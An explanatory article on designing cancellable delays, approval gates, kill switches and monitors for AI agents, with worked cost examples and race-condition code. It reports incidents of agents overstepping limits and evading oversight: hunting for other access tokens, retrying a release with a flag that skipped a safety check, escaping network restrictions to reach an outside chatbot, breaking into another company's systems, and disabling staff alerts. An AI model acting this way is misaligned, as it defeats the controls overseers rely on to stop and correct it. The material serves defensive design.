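# Cancellable delays and kill switches for AI systems

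## What a cancellable delay and a kill switch do

A cancellable delay is a short, announced wait before an automated action. A person can cancel the action during the wait; otherwise it goes ahead. A kill switch is a control that halts all or part of a running system, whatever the system is doing at the time. Both now matter in practice to people who build or review AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions such as sending messages, running code or paying bills.

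Gmail's Undo Send feature is a familiar cancellable delay. After the user clicks Send, a "Message sent" notice appears with an Undo option, but Gmail holds the message until a set time runs out. If the user clicks Undo before then, the draft comes back and no recipient learns of the message. Google's name for the delay, "Send cancellation period", is more accurate than "Message sent" or "Undo", because the message has not yet left. *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists settings of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds.

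Gmail's Undo Send began as an experiment. Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015) announced it as a formal setting, switched off for everyone who had not used the experimental version. By the time Levine published *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023), the default was a five-second delay. A user who never opens the settings page therefore has a cancellation window (the time during which cancelling is still possible) of five seconds. That is probably enough for someone who spots a missing attachment just after clicking, but it does little for someone who regrets the whole message a minute later. A longer window would help the second person but delay every other email they send.

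### Cancelling, undoing and recalling

The feature cancels an email before it is sent, so neither Levine's word "recall" nor the button's label, "Undo", fits. The difference between cancelling an action and reversing it matters a good deal when the action is more serious than an email. People can cancel an action only until the commit, the moment it takes effect.

Cancelling happens before the commit, so the action never takes place and there is nothing to repair. Undoing happens afterwards and reverses an effect by means that the operator controls. For example, an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup or switch a server back to its old configuration. Recalling also happens afterwards, but other people now control the effect, so the operator has to ask them to reverse it. A sender can ask the recipients of a misdirected email to delete it, but some may have already read or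 forwarded it.

A cancellation works if it arrives in time. An undo works only if a backup exists and nobody has since built anything on the changed state. A recall depends on the speed and goodwill of people the operator may not be able to identify. So a reviewer who finds an "Undo" button in an agent's interface should ask when the action is committed. If the agent has already sent an order to an outside supplier when the button appears, pressing it starts a recall, and a user who has learned from Gmail to trust such buttons will expect too much of it.

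### Where the delay sits on the scale of automation

Engineers had described this arrangement long before Gmail existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines were out of reach at the time, but computers could do part of the work. The paper lists ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything (level 1) to a computer that decides everything and ignores the person (level 10).

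Three adjacent levels of the scale matter here. Published versions of the scale differ, so the table below uses the short version that *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces from Sheridan (1992). Each phrase describes what the computer does after it has picked an action.

| Level | Wording | If nobody responds | Last chance to prevent the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Nothing happens | Any time before approval |
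| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The action goes ahead when the time runs out | The end of the window |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs humans" | The action has already happened | None |

Level 5 is an approval gate, where the action waits until a person expressly approves it. Level 6 is the cancellable delay. At level 7, the person receives a report after the action and can only undo or recall what was done.

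Suppose an agent decides at noon to delete an old customer database, and everyone who could respond is at lunch until one. At level 5, the database is still there at one, and the work that depended on the deletion is an hour late. At level 6, with a ten-minute window, the agent deletes the database at 12:10, although nobody has looked at the decision. At level 7, it deletes the database at noon. The outcomes differ because each level has a different default on silence, meaning what the system does if nobody responds in time. Level 6 gives a better result than level 7 only if somebody is there to use the window.

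The wording of level 6 has changed over the years, and its time requirement has weakened. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) uses the original 1978 table, in which the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". That wording requires a window long enough for somebody to react, while the later phrase "a restricted time" requires only that the window end. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for the oil and gas industry, prints a revised eight-level scale in which the computer acts "unless human disapproves", with no mention of time. A product with a half-second window would satisfy both later versions but not the original.

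The 1978 table listed the elementary functions of person and computer, such as requesting options, approving an action and starting it. Johnson and colleagues also found that it has no function for stopping an action, which Level 6 requires. They attribute the omission to the scale treating work as a sequence in which the computer takes its turn and then the person does. In practice, a person can stop an action in time only if they monitor the computer while it acts, usually alongside other work.

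In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan presents the scale as an answer to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and adds that guidance for design "was never intended in the original paper". Canellas and Haga (2020) make the same point in *Unsafe At Any Level*, where they criticize the levels that the US road-safety regulator uses for automated cars. They cite Sheridan's 2018 remark that his levels were not "a prescription for designing automation". They object that such scales rank what the machine can do and leave out how the person is supposed to work with it, so the person is left with whatever tasks the designers could not automate.

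The scale also covers less than its later users assumed. As Johnson and colleagues point out, its original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and a level that fits one step may not fit the next. Specifying "level 6" therefore settles only what happens if nobody responds. It leaves open how long the window lasts, who is told about it, and whether that person can judge the action.

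### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers have simpler terms for the same choice. Management by consent means the automation may not act until the pilot expressly agrees, which is how an approval gate works. Management by exception means the automation can start actions on its own, and the pilot steps in when something looks wrong. A cancellable delay is a form of management by exception with a guaranteed pause before the action.

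*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. But they moved towards management by exception when time pressure was high, the workload was heavy, or the task was not critical. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% reported that automation had surprised them at some point.

These are stated preferences, so they cannot show which arrangement is safer. People want to stop approving every step when they are busy, but that is also when they are most likely to let a cancellable delay run out without reading the proposed action. This may not matter much for non-critical tasks. For a critical task under time pressure, the pilots' answers support both arrangements, and a designer cannot choose between them by asking users which they prefer.

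In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a chapter on how a person might delegate work to uncrewed aircraft, Miller (2005) distinguishes "approval" authority from "override" authority. With approval authority, the subordinate (here the automation) submits a plan and cannot proceed until the supervisor accepts it. With override authority, the subordinate proceeds unless the supervisor intervenes, and the two may agree on a lag during which the subordinate has to wait for an override. That lag is the cancellation window. Miller warns that nobody can guarantee the person will intervene in time, and that the intervention may itself make the system unstable.

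The lag is optional in Miller's scheme. Without it, the subordinate starts at once, and the supervisor can only interrupt work already under way, which requires a kill switch.

### How a kill switch differs

A cancellable delay applies to one proposed action. The system announces what it is about to do and when, so the person knows there is something to review and how long they have to review it. A kill switch applies to a process that is already running, and no announcement prompts anyone to use it. Somebody has to discover that something is wrong, decide that it is bad enough to justify a stop, and reach the control, all while the system keeps running. Canellas and Haga note that engineers have known since the 1950s that people are poor at monitoring for long periods, which makes discovery the least reliable step.

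Suppose an agent in a customer-service department starts paying out wrong refunds, one every two seconds. An employee notices after ten minutes and needs another minute to decide to stop it and find the switch. The system then takes 20 seconds to stop because it finishes the payments in its queue. Those 20 seconds are the stop latency, the time between the stop command and the system's last effect on the world.

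- Before anyone notices, the agent pays 300 wrong refunds.
- While the employee decides and finds the switch, it pays 30 more.
- During the stop latency it pays another 10.

The kill switch worked perfectly and stopped any further refunds, but 340 had already gone out. The company has to recall those by asking the customers for its money back.

Now suppose that each refund had waited 15 minutes before the commit. When the employee acts after 11 minutes, no payment has left, and all of them can be cancelled. Whether the employee would have acted that early depends on how they found the error. If it was visible in the list of waiting refunds, they could have cancelled every refund in time. If they noticed only because customers called about money they had not asked for, no calls would have come during those first 15 minutes, and the delay would only have postponed the mistake and its discovery.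 A delay protects against errors that a person can recognise in the proposed action. If an error shows only in its consequences, the best a person can do is watch the running system and stop it early.

A delay covers only the actions that a designer has chosen to hold, and anything the agent does by another route takes effect at once. A kill switch also stops activity the designer did not anticipate, but it is nearly useless against a single quick action with permanent effects. For example, shutting down a mail program a second after it has delivered a confidential file to a stranger cannot undo the disclosure.

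Cancelling a held action leaves everything as it was, but halting a process midway can leave a database half-moved or a robot arm holding a load in the air. A kill switch therefore needs a safe state, one that the system can reach from the point where it was stopped and in which it does no further harm. Standards for emergency stops on industrial machinery cover this at length. The kill switch and the cancellable delay also have to work together. If an operator halts an agent but the timers on its held actions keep running in another program, those actions will still commit.

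### Interruptibility

Interruptibility is a broader term for the ability to step in at all. In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. One of its ten principles is interruptibility. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define it as the power of the people in charge to pause, redirect or stop an agent and to reverse what it has done, both "safely" and "at any point". The agent must also have no way to interfere with the controls they use.

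The definition covers pausing and redirecting an agent as well as stopping it. Pausing keeps the work so that the agent can resume it, and redirecting changes the agent's course without abandoning the task. Bengio and colleagues accordingly advise developers to provide graduated responses, from slowing the agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to ending it. These options are useful in practice because a person who can only intervene by destroying an hour of useful work will hesitate over a doubtful case, and the refund example shows the harm that hesitation can cause.

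Reversing, or undoing in the sense given earlier, is a different demand because it depends less on the agent than on the files, accounts and outside parties the agent has affected. Bengio and colleagues reflect this by making whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects. An operator may be able to interrupt an agent at any moment but have no way to retrieve what it has sent. It is therefore clearer to use "interruptibility" only for pausing, redirecting and stopping without interference, and to treat reversal as a separate capability that only some actions allow.

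"Safely" and "at any point" can also conflict. An agent drafting a document can stop between any two words, but one halfway through replacing the software on a hospital's servers may do more damage by stopping at once than by finishing the current step. In that case, "at any point" has to mean that the system accepts the stop command at any point and carries it out at the next safe one. This wait counts as stop latency, and the designer has to justify its length.

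The clause on tampering is the hardest to satisfy. Bengio and colleagues want shutdown controls to operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system, so that stopping the agent does not require its cooperation. Their reason, which does not apply to Gmail, is that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or get around a shutdown to preserve its goals. Researchers use "corrigibility" for the opposite disposition, a readiness to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. The companion report concentrates on controls for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and explicitly excludes agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals. Its advice to separate the switch from the agent is sound engineering for both groups, but the report presents that advice as sufficient guidance only for the first.

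## Choosing which actions to hold, and enforcing the hold

For each action an agent proposes, a designer can have the system execute and record it immediately, hold it for a cancellation window, or keep it behind an approval gate. Immediate execution takes nobody's time but prevents no errors. An approval gate can prevent the most errors, but someone has to read and answer every proposal. With a cancellable delay, a person has to act only on the proposals they want to stop.

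An agent performs many kinds of action, so a single setting for all of them will be too strict for some and too loose for others. Four facts are usually enough to choose each action's setting: whether the operator can reverse the action, how much damage it could do, how often the agent does it, and whether anyone will be watching.

### Four facts about an action

Reversibility is the first thing to consider because it can be enough to decide whether to hold an action. If the operator can undo an action easily and completely, holding it gains very little. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, applies this principle in its "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may edit files inside the user's project folder without any check because the user can review those edits through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.

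If the operator cannot undo an action, the designer should decide how much protection it needs by considering the worst plausible result rather than the typical one. Most emails are harmless, but one with the wrong attachment can disclose a customer's medical records.

The frequency of approval requests matters because attention is limited. A person can carefully consider one request a month, but probably not forty a day. A cancellable delay is also useful only if somebody is watching while the action is held.

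Each way of handling actions costs, per action, roughly the expected loss from errors that slip through plus the cost of people's time and of waiting. In an example with invented figures, an agent sends 40 emails a day, and one in 200 contains an error. A person who glances at the waiting emails catches 40% of the errors, and the glance and the short wait cost 5 cents per email. A person who must approve each email catches 80% but spends 30 seconds on it, which costs 50 cents at $60 an hour.

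| Treatment | Errors caught | Time and waiting, per email | Total per email if an error costs $200 | Total per email if an error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute at once | 0% | $0.00 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Cancellable delay | 40% | $0.05 | $0.65 | $6.05 |
| Approval gate | 80% | $0.50 | $0.70 | $2.50 |

With $200 errors the delay is slightly cheaper than the gate, but with $2,000 errors the gate is much cheaper. If nobody is watching, the delay catches nothing and costs $1.05 in the $200 case, which is worse than having no control. The gate also becomes less useful if forty approvals a day wear the reviewer down. If they catch only half the errors but still spend 30 seconds on each email, the gate costs $1.00, including the reviewer's time, which is no better than letting the agent send everything.

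### Five actions of one office agent

The table below applies the four facts to an agent that handles correspondence and accounts for a small company.

| Action | Can the operator reverse it? | Largest plausible loss | How often | Is anyone watching? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | There is nothing to reverse | Small for most files | Hundreds of times a day | No | Execute at once |
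| Editing a draft | Yes, from the version history | An hour's work | Dozens of times a day | Sometimes | Execute at once |
| Sending an email | No, the sender can only ask for a recall | A leak of confidential data | 40 times a day | Usually, in office hours | Cancellable delay |
| Paying an invoice | Only if the payee or the bank returns the money | The whole amount | Five times a week | The bookkeeper, in office hours | Approval gate |
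| Deleting a database | Only from a backup | The company's records | Once or twice a year | Not reliably | Approval gate |

Reading files can be risky even though it changes nothing. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads automatically for that reason, but one incident Anthropic reports began when an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode blocks searches of that kind. Nobody can review hundreds of reads a day, so it is better to deny the agent access to files it has no reason to read than to delay its reads.

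An edit to a document qualifies for immediate execution only while the document is still a draft and the agent cannot delete its version history. If the document is a web page that customers can already see, the edit is a publication and belongs in the same row as the email.

The email and invoice rows both need exceptions. An email with an attachment should go through an approval gate if the recipient is outside the company and has never received one before. A $300 payment to the usual account of a supplier the company pays every month can go through after a cancellable delay. The bookkeeper then has fewer requests to answer and more time to check new payees and changed account numbers, where a fraudulent invoice is likely to show up.

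For the database, a designer can often improve on an approval gate alone by splitting the deletion into two steps. The agent first disconnects the database, so that no program can use it, and the executor deletes it 30 days later. In the refund example, a delay could not help with errors that appeared only in their consequences. Disconnecting the database first lets such errors appear during the delay, before the data is deleted. If the payroll program still depends on the database, it will fail at the next payday, and an administrator can reconnect the data in minutes. The disconnection can itself do harm, so an approval gate remains sensible, but if the approver makes a mistake, the database can be reconnected before it is deleted.

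### Why approval gates wear out

Claude Code normally asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic says users accept 93% of these requests and describes the result as approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% figure alone does not prove this. Most of the proposals may have deserved approval, and even a perfectly attentive user would then have accepted most of them. Measuring fatigue would require knowing how many harmful proposals users accepted and whether they missed more as the day went on. Still, the explanation is plausible, because someone who has approved the last twenty requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

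Fatigue can also lead users to remove the gate altogether. Claude Code has an option that disables all permission requests, and a user tired of approving harmless commands can turn it on and lose protection against dangerous ones too. The airline pilots surveyed on automation likewise moved away from management by consent when they were busy. Busy people have less reason to abandon approval if designers require it only for a few serious actions.

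Auto mode delegates approval to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow or block a proposed action. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged. Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions.

- On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. With the second stage added, the figure was 0.4%.
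- On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system 17%.
- On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places where it did not belong, the first stage missed 1.8% and the full system 5.7%.

The second stage reduces interruptions from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an office agent and also the least certain. It comes from a sample with only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

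In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. People who approve requests quickly may well make the same mistake, because the action is related to what they asked for.

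None of these tests compares the classifier with a human reviewer. Anthropic recommends auto mode to users who would otherwise disable approval requests, and warns that it does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. A classifier could also filter actions before they reach an approval gate, so that people review only the flagged ones. They would have far fewer requests to read, but would never see the actions the classifier missed.

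### Choosing the default on silence

If nobody responds, a cancellable delay lets the action proceed and an approval gate keeps it on hold. A designer can use the same notice and time limit with either default, and can switch defaults as circumstances change. The office agent might make routine payments after a 30-minute window while the bookkeeper is at work, but hold the same payments overnight.

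The choice depends on which mistake has the larger expected loss: carrying out a wrong action or failing to carry out a right one. Suppose one invoice in a hundred is wrong, the company cannot recover a wrong payment, and a late payment costs a $20 fee. If no one responds about a $5,000 invoice, paying it has an expected loss of $50 and stopping has an expected loss of just under $20, so the payment should wait. For a $300 invoice, paying has an expected loss of $3, so the payment should go ahead.

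The one-in-a-hundred figure applies only if the bookkeeper's silence is not evidence about the invoice. If the bookkeeper has read the notice and done nothing, the invoice is probably more reliable than average, but if the bookkeeper is on holiday, it is no more reliable than before the notice went out. A system that can distinguish these situations can use a different default for each.

Stopping can be riskier than acting. If an agent proposes to block a stolen company card and nobody answers, stopping leaves the thief able to use it. The company can easily unblock the card later, so the agent should block it if nobody answers, or even without waiting for an answer.

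Two commercial systems default to stopping when there is no user to ask. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company monitors its Astra models for unauthorised behaviour. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the system may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. If the task came through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use, it stops. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If it is running without a screen on which to ask, it ends the process. These defaults may also stop legitimate work, as OpenAI acknowledges.

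### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that OpenAI staff must pause flagged activity unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI had published the rule a month earlier, after some of its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the details.

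Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity while the model produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If a critical security boundary seems to be at risk, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at the highest priority. If those teams cannot "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

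Under this rule, responders pause the agent if they are still unsure when the time runs out. They do not need to show that it is doing harm. This is sensible for a possible security breach, because the evidence is likely to be incomplete in the first half-hour and a team that needed certainty before acting might wait far too long.

OpenAI's procedure differs from a cancellable delay because the suspicious activity keeps running while people investigate. The pause is delayed by 30 minutes, and responders can cancel it by proving a false alarm. If both steps take the full time allowed, the agent has an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. OpenAI could instead pause first and investigate afterwards, but every false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work. Its post gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often that would happen.

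The rule also covers a team that has looked at an alert and cannot decide, but not an alert that nobody answers. As OpenAI described the rule in August, people carry out the pause, so the activity continues if nobody responds. OpenAI intends to close this gap. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company wrote to two members of Congress on 2 September about automated shutdown capabilities, and that its end goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues.

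Staff can acknowledge an alert quickly and still take hours to stop a run. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that there was confusion over whether to stop the run. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

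Acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it. A system that treats the acknowledgement as a response may stop sending reminders and leave the decision to one confused person. The timer should therefore keep running after the acknowledgement and stop only if someone records a finding that the alarm is false. If nobody does so in time, a program should carry out the pause.

Asynchronous monitoring cannot hold an action, even if someone responds promptly to a flag. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, explains that the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for the review. A payment can go out before the monitor flags it, so OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

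### From proposal to commit

Once a designer has decided to hold an action, the system has to enforce the hold. This needs a separate program, here called the executor, which has the passwords and connections required to carry out the action. The agent can only submit requests to it. A held action then passes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the action, and the executor stores a fixed copy with every detail, such as the recipient, the text and the attachments of an email.
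2. The executor announces the action to the person responsible and checks that the notice arrived.
3. The executor holds the action and starts the timer.
4. Either a person cancels the action, or the timer runs out and the executor commits it.
5. The executor logs what happened.

The stored copy has to stay unchanged after the notice goes out because the person's decision applies only to what they saw. If the agent could still change the recipient, it could carry out an action the person hadn't reviewed. Any change should create a new proposal with a new notice and a full cancellation window.

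The notice should identify the exact target. In another incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computer cluster, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. A notice reading "Cancel your job" would have looked correct, but including the job's number and owner would have given the user a chance to see the mistake.

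For the same reason, the executor should write the notice from the stored copy, not from the agent's description. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads, so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. People may need some explanation to understand a proposal, but it should appear below the facts, labeled as the agent's.

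### Why the executor keeps the timer

Instructing the agent to wait ten minutes before sending an email is simpler but less reliable, because the agent must remember the instruction and measure the time. A language model has no clock running between its responses. If the agent restarts during the window, or a summary of its earlier work omits the waiting email, nobody can predict whether it will send the email early, twice or never. The agent must also recognise a cancellation, which arrives as just another message to interpret.

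An agent may try to get around the wait to finish a task. Anthropic reports that after a safety check rejected a software release, an agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. If the executor keeps the timer and is the only program that can send email, the agent has no option to skip the wait.

The last condition is easy to break by accident. An agent that cannot send email directly may still be able to write a program that does. Claude Code users often create standing permissions for convenience, and some of these let the agent run any code. Auto mode suspends the permissions it recognises as this broad, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. It also examines the contents of programs the agent has written before they run, and checks tasks the agent hands to other agents. Anthropic admits that any list of overly broad permissions will be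 incomplete. Keeping the email password out of the agent's reach is more dependable, because nobody has to foresee every route.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that can halt the company's research workloads. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with this service whether the job may continue. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI put the check in that software because its research code is decentralised and changes frequently, making it unsuitable for critical protections.

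Halting the agent leaves the executor's timers running. Cutting off the model does not solve this, because the underlying process can continue after Control Room has refused it further output, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The stop command therefore also has to reach the executor, which should suspend all the actions it holds for that agent until a person has reviewed them.

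### When a cancellation and a commit collide

Suppose the window for an email ends at 12:10:00, and the user clicks Cancel a fraction of a second earlier. In a carelessly built system, the following can happen:

- At 12:10:00.00, the executor looks up the email's state and finds "held", so it prepares to send.
- At 12:10:00.01, the cancellation arrives. The cancelling program also finds "held".
- At 12:10:00.02, the cancelling program changes the state to "cancelled" and tells the user that it has succeeded.
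- At 12:10:00.03, the executor sends the email.

Each program checked the state before acting, and each check was correct at the time. The error occurred because the state changed between the executor's check and its next step. A longer window does not remove the problem, since people can still cancel at its last moment.

The remedy is to combine the check and the change into one atomic operation, which a database performs as a single step that no other program can interrupt. To commit email number 17, the executor sends the database this command:

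`UPDATE actions SET state = 'committing' WHERE id = 17 AND state = 'held'`

The cancelling program sends the same command with "cancelled" in place of "committing". Whichever command the database runs first changes the state. The second changes nothing because the state is no longer "held", and the database reports that it altered no rows. The executor sends the email only if its own command succeeded. Either outcome is acceptable as long as the user is told the truth, so the user sees "Cancelled" only if the cancelling program's command succeeded, and otherwise sees that the cancellation came too late.

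This works only if both programs use the same up-to-date record. Large systems often keep temporary copies of such records to save time, and a program that reads an old copy may act on permission that somebody has already withdrawn. Raj reports that Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job's output because it stores earlier permissions for a short time, and that OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. That delay may be tolerable for a training run that lasts days, but it would make cancelling useless in a system with a ten-second window.

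If the executor crashes just after changing the state to "committing", it will not know when it restarts whether the action took place, and trying again could send a second email or payment. The executor should therefore send each payment with a unique reference number, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and reject it. If the outside service cannot detect duplicates, the executor should leave the action unresolved and ask a person to find out what happened.

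### Checking the conditions again

The facts that justified an action can change while it waits. A colleague may pay the same invoice by hand, or a customer may withdraw the complaint that the agent's email answers. The bookkeeper had no objection to the payment when the notice came and has no reason to look again. So the executor has to check the important conditions when the window ends, immediately before the commit.

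For the invoice, the executor would check that the bill is still unpaid, that the supplier's account number has not changed, and that the agent still has permission to make payments. For the database, it would check that no program has started using it since the proposal. If any condition fails, the executor should cancel the action and tell the agent why. It should not adjust the payment and send it, because nobody has reviewed the adjusted version.

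Approval gates need this check even more, because an approved action may wait for hours before it runs. An approval should cover one stored proposal and expire. Some of the errors Anthropic found in its classifier came from treating an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for a new one. An executor that let old approvals cover new actions would make the same mistake every time.

### If the notice never arrives

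A person cannot cancel an action they have not heard about, so the executor should start the timer only when it receives confirmation that the notice was delivered. If it starts the timer when it sends the notice, a failure in the messaging service will let every held action run after its delay without anyone having had a chance to cancel it, and nothing on the screen will look wrong. If no confirmation comes, the executor can try a second channel or a second person. After a fixed period, it should apply the default that the designer has chosen for an unreachable reviewer, which for most actions worth holding should be to stop.

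In Control Room, all requests for model output fail if the service itself becomes unavailable, so an outage halts the work instead of removing the protection. An office agent that follows the same principle will accumulate unsent emails during an outage. When the service recovers, the executor should announce these emails and start their timers at a rate that a person can follow. If it announced 200 emails at once, no one could read them all before the cancellation windows closed.

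The agent must have no control over the notices. The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI agent switched off automatic alerts to staff after interpreting ordinary coding instructions as permission to do so.

Confirmation of delivery shows only that a notice reached a device. The log should therefore record whether anyone opened the notice, with different entries for "approved", "seen and not cancelled" and "no response". If all three appear as "approved", an investigator will later see approvals that nobody gave. Separate entries also let the company count how many windows expire before anyone sees the notice. If most of the agent's emails go out before anyone has opened the notice, the delay gives almost no protection, and the company should either find someone to watch for notices or hold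 the serious emails until someone approves them.

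## Calculating how long the window should be

Once the executor can enforce a hold, someone has to choose how many seconds it lasts. The window should be long enough for someone to read the notice, but not so long that it delays every correct action too much just to stop a few wrong ones.

### The shortest useful window

Before the commit, the notice has to reach a person's screen, the person has to see it, understand the proposed action, decide that it is wrong and press Cancel, and the cancellation then has to reach the executor. The total time for these steps is the time budget, and a window shorter than that gives no protection. The table shows invented figures for an employee at a desk who reviews an agent's emails. The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of responses are complete.

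| Stage | Average | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the notice | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Noticing it | 3.0 s | 12 s |
| Understanding the action | 4.0 s | 15 s |
| Deciding | 1.5 s | 6 s |
| Pressing Cancel | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Cancellation reaches the executor | 0.3 s | 1 s |
| Sum | 10.0 s | 38 s |

A ten-second window is probably too short, even though it matches the average response time. Response times usually have a long tail: most people answer quickly, but a few take several times as long. In the worked example below, where the average is also 10 seconds, a ten-second window would miss 37% of cancellations. Catching 95% would require a 26-second window.

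That is less than the 38 seconds in the table because one person is rarely slow at every stage. Timing the whole sequence and taking a high percentile of the totals is therefore better than adding up the slow figures. If the executor starts its timer only when it receives confirmation of delivery, the window doesn't include the first stage, but the action still has to wait for it.

The separate stages are still useful for deciding what to speed up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the response to a misbehaving agent into the delays before a monitor flags it, before a person reviews the flag, and before somebody fixes the problem. When OpenAI was slow to stop the agent that had reached an outside chatbot, the third delay took up almost all of the time. The first two together took at most 18 minutes, so halving them would have saved no more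 than nine.

### The longest sensible window

A window is too long when waiting does more harm than the error would. If an agent proposes to turn off a leaking water valve, a minute's delay may do more damage than briefly closing the wrong valve. Most office actions are less urgent, but many go stale. A reply in a live chat is useless once the customer has left, and a price quotation may expire at five o'clock. The executor's final check will stop a stale action, but if the window regularly outlasts the useful life of the action, the agent won't get its work done.

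Sometimes reviewers need a longer window than the task allows. If a chat reply has to go out within 10 seconds and reviewers need 26 seconds to review it, no cancellable delay will work. The designer then has to let the agent reply at once, restrict what it can say, or pass the conversation to a person.

Engineers of automated cars make the same comparison. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* adds up the time a driver needs to react, take hold of the controls and stabilise the car, then compares the total with the time left before the car reaches the hazard. If there is too little time, the car strengthens its warning and starts braking or steering by itself.

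Some cars on the road give their drivers too short a window. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle trials in which one car warned its driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another averaged 0.47 seconds. The study puts the average driver's reaction time at about 2.72 seconds, so almost nobody could have acted on either warning in time.

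### What a window gains and what it costs

Between the two bounds, the best length depends on how quickly people respond and how much is at stake. For each held action, let:

- p be the chance that the action is wrong;
- a be the chance that an attentive person would recognise the error;
- L be the loss that cancelling would avoid;
- c be the cost of each second of delay;
- F(T) be the share of cancellations that people make by time T.

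The average net gain per action from a window of T seconds is:

`G(T) = p·a·L·F(T) − c·T`

The window prevents a loss only if the action is wrong, the person can recognise the error, and the cancellation comes in time. The drawbacks of waiting apply to every action, including the correct ones.

Suppose that one action in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01), an attentive person would recognise half the errors (a = 0.5), and each error costs $200. Waiting costs one cent per second, or $36 an hour. Nobody can respond in less than 2 seconds, and after that response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 seconds, so F(T) = 1 − e^(−(T−2)/8). The exponential distribution is a simple way to represent many quick responses and a few slow ones.

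| Window | Cancellations made in time | Net gain per action if a = 0.5 | Net gain per action if a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 31% | $0.26 | −$0.02 |
| 10 s | 63% | $0.53 | −$0.04 |
| 22 s | 92% | $0.70 | −$0.13 |
| 30 s | 97% | $0.67 | −$0.20 |
| 60 s | 99.9% | $0.40 | −$0.50 |
| 100 s | Almost 100% | $0.00 | −$0.90 |

With a = 0.5, each extra second is worth adding to the window as long as it prevents more than one cent of expected loss. This holds up to about 22 seconds, where the net gain is about $0.70 per action. Over 200 actions, the agent makes two errors on average, and a person could recognise one of them. A 22-second window prevents about $184 of the $200 that error would cost, and the waiting costs about $44.

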